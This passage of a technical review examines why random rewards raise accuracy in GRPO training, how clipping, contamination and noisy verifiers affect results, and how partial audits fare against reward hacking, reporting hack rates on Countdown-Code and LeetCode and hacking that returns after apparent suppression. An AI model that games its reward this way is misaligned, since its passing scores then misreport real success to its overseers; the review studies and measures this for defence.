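Normalization cannot be the cause. Random rewards are drawn the same way for every output in a group, and normalized advantages sum to zero within the group, so each output's expected advantage is zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* for rewards set by a fair coin toss, and the argument holds for any other probability.

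*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping of the probability ratio, which GRPO inherits from PPO. Suppose a token's advantage is +1 or −1 at random and its ratio has reached 1.3, above the usual limit of 1.2. Clipping removes the gradient when the advantage is +1 but keeps it when the advantage is −1, so the average multiplier on the score is −0.65 and the token becomes less likely again. A token that started with a probability above 0.83 can never reach the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits rare tokens more than common ones, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these include reasoning in the style of computer code, which may help it solve math problems.

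A second explanation is contamination: the model may have seen the test problems before training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, gives the main evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the last 40% of a problem from the first 60% for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Random rewards might therefore help the model recall memorized answers. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent set of competition problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

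Chen and colleagues dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose when they switched it off. They also found gains in the QwQ family and in a stronger Llama model, though the Llama model too showed signs of contamination. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150.

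They also prove that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction at their settings. This is weaker evidence than the unclipped runs because the proof compares average absolute sizes. The unclipped part has a random sign, so it tends to cancel over many updates, but a much smaller correction could still add up if it kept pointing the same way.

The paper's explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. It measures the damage as the total advantage that correct answers lose when random rewards replace true ones. If n of the G answers are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, which shrinks as n approaches G. But true rewards would have given the correct answers exactly this total, so under random rewards their total advantage averages zero. The formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why their accuracy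 rises.

Other critics doubt there is much to explain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reported gains should at least exceed those from adding a few worked examples to the untrained model's prompt, which requires no training. According to Chen and colleagues, another group found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

*Checking the Checkers* considers the question still open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the cause, accuracy on a familiar benchmark can rise by 20 points even when the reward carries no information. An experiment that compares reward estimators by accuracy therefore needs a random-reward run as a control, or a second measure, such as the share of hacks, that the model's existing knowledge is less likely to improve.

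### Fully checked rewards at small scale

When the judge scores every output, the choice of normalization may make little difference. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K for 80 steps in groups of eight. Four variants of GRPO, some of which divide by the standard deviation, reached average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%. Two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Centered advantages beat the standard method in both seeds, by 0.3 and 1.8 points.

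The theory predicts a small effect here because, when every pass/fail reward is checked, normalization only reweights the prompts, and the reweighting is slight in groups of eight. The result does not apply to random audits with large corrections, where normalization can reverse the direction of the policy update.

Clipping mattered much more in a separate test by Hou, which used each batch for 32 consecutive updates, so by the end the policy had moved well away from the one that generated the outputs. Two clipped methods did no worse than training on fresh outputs. Multiplying by the ratio of new to old probabilities without clipping lowered scores by 4.6 and 6.3 points, and not correcting for the drift lowered them by 4.5 and 3.5. Clipping introduces bias, but here it prevented a few extreme ratios from dominating the update. In the random-reward runs of Chen and colleagues, ratios rarely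 reached the clipping limit, so there were fewer extreme ratios for clipping to control.

Hou also reversed 10% of the verdicts at random during training. Two runs with different seeds kept 91% and 106% of the accuracy gain achieved with correct verdicts. With 30% reversed, they kept 61% and 83% on a different set of problems. Hou argues that normalization exactly cancels the effect of the errors on the expected update, because the average verdict is the true reward, shifted and rescaled.

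This argument is wrong because random errors change individual rewards, not just their average. Normalization cancels a shift and a rescaling that apply to every reward in a group, but random errors add variation that affects the divisor. Under El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, 10% errors shorten the normalized update in large groups to 80% of its length on a prompt with a 50% success rate and to 50% on one with a 5% success rate. The direction on each prompt stays the same, and the optimizer can absorb a change in length shared by all prompts, which is enough to explain why the errors do so little harm.

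The same verdicts were far less useful for choosing among finished answers. A perfect judge picking the best of 32 answers raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. With 10% of verdicts reversed, only 57% of this gain remained. Taking a maximum is nonlinear, so the errors do not average out as they do over many training updates.

### Measured bias and noise

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured bias and noise directly in simulated control tasks. Accuracy after training does not show how much of a loss comes from each. They compared GRPO with PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Using these predictions in place of part of the actual outcome lowers the noise but adds bias if the predictions are wrong.

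They describe an estimator by two numbers. Its alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its expected update and the true gradient, so c = 1 means the direction is right on average. Its noise scale ν is its variance for a single attempt divided by the squared length of its expected update. For a batch of B attempts, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is approximately

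c/√(1 + ν/B).

Larger batches reduce the effect of noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Bias that only changes the length of the update does not affect c, so centering has perfect alignment even though its squared error includes some bias.

To measure alignment, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts with a fixed policy. In a task where a simulated animal learns to run, the formula predicted the measured cosines at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003. PPO had lower alignment than GRPO at every checkpoint after the first 500 updates, but it had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale grew from 144 in episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 in episodes of 200.

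Training followed the same pattern. PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. In math training with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, while GRPO led or tied with batches of 1,024 or more. In training agents to work in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with smaller batches, and the methods tied at 2,048. Wei and colleagues did not measure gradients in the language models, so the evidence for the explanation there is that the results follow the same pattern.

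The formula also applies to audits. At audit rate p, a plain audited pass/fail reward has the same mean as under a full audit, but its mean square is 1/p times as large. Random audits therefore also multiply 1 + ν by 1/p, as long as the trainer does not center the rewards. At a 1% audit rate, the noise scale is roughly 100 times as large, so a batch has to be about 100 times as large for its gradient to point in the right direction equally well.

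A biased estimator can therefore be the better choice over a wide range of batch sizes. Suppose a biased estimator has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, and an unbiased one has a noise scale of 10,000. By the formula, the biased estimator points closer to the true gradient in batches of up to 17,500 outputs. If its alignment is negative, however, larger batches make it point more consistently away from the true gradient. The low-pass rule at a 28% audit rate seems to have positive alignment, while normalization that reinforces hacks on average has negative alignment.

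### Audit rates near 1%

None of these experiments tested an audit rate close to 1%. The lowest rate Li and colleagues tested was 10%. Moya and colleagues audited 100%, 50% and 25% of accepted answers while training a model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The simple check used to accept answers looked only at the last two digits. After training with ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed this check but only 2.2% were correct. Averaged over five seeds, training with the projected audit correction described in the first section produced 97.2% correct answers under a full audit and 95.2% when the judge audited 25% of accepted answers.

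The success did not transfer to another environment. When Li and colleagues adapted the method to Countdown-Code, hacks rose from about 25% to 64.8% of outputs, whereas without the projection they fell to 15.2%. The adaptation used a different measure of distance between updates because the original version made the policy collapse within one step.

Training with a 1% audit rate would be much harder than with 28%. Each Countdown-Code batch has 256 outputs, about 65 of them hacks at the start. At 28%, the judge catches about 18 hacks per step, and each receives −5.94. At 1%, it would catch none in about half of the steps, and a caught hack would receive −198.8. Catching 18 per step would require batches of more than 7,000 outputs. The damage from noise and the effects of normalization and clipping could all be much worse at 1% than at 28%, but runs at 28% cannot measure how much worse.

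The existing runs also use small models, mostly with one to three seeds. That is enough to detect a large effect, such as the difference between 0.82% and 19% hacks, but not to reliably detect a difference of two or three percentage points. Short runs can make a delay in hacking look like prevention. In one LeetCode run with a 10% audit rate, Li and colleagues used the low-pass rule with a penalty of −11.5, and hacks fell to about 2% of outputs by steps 16 to 20. By the last five of the 40 steps, hacks had risen to 10%, and when training continued with a fresh optimizer, they reached 45% within ten more steps.
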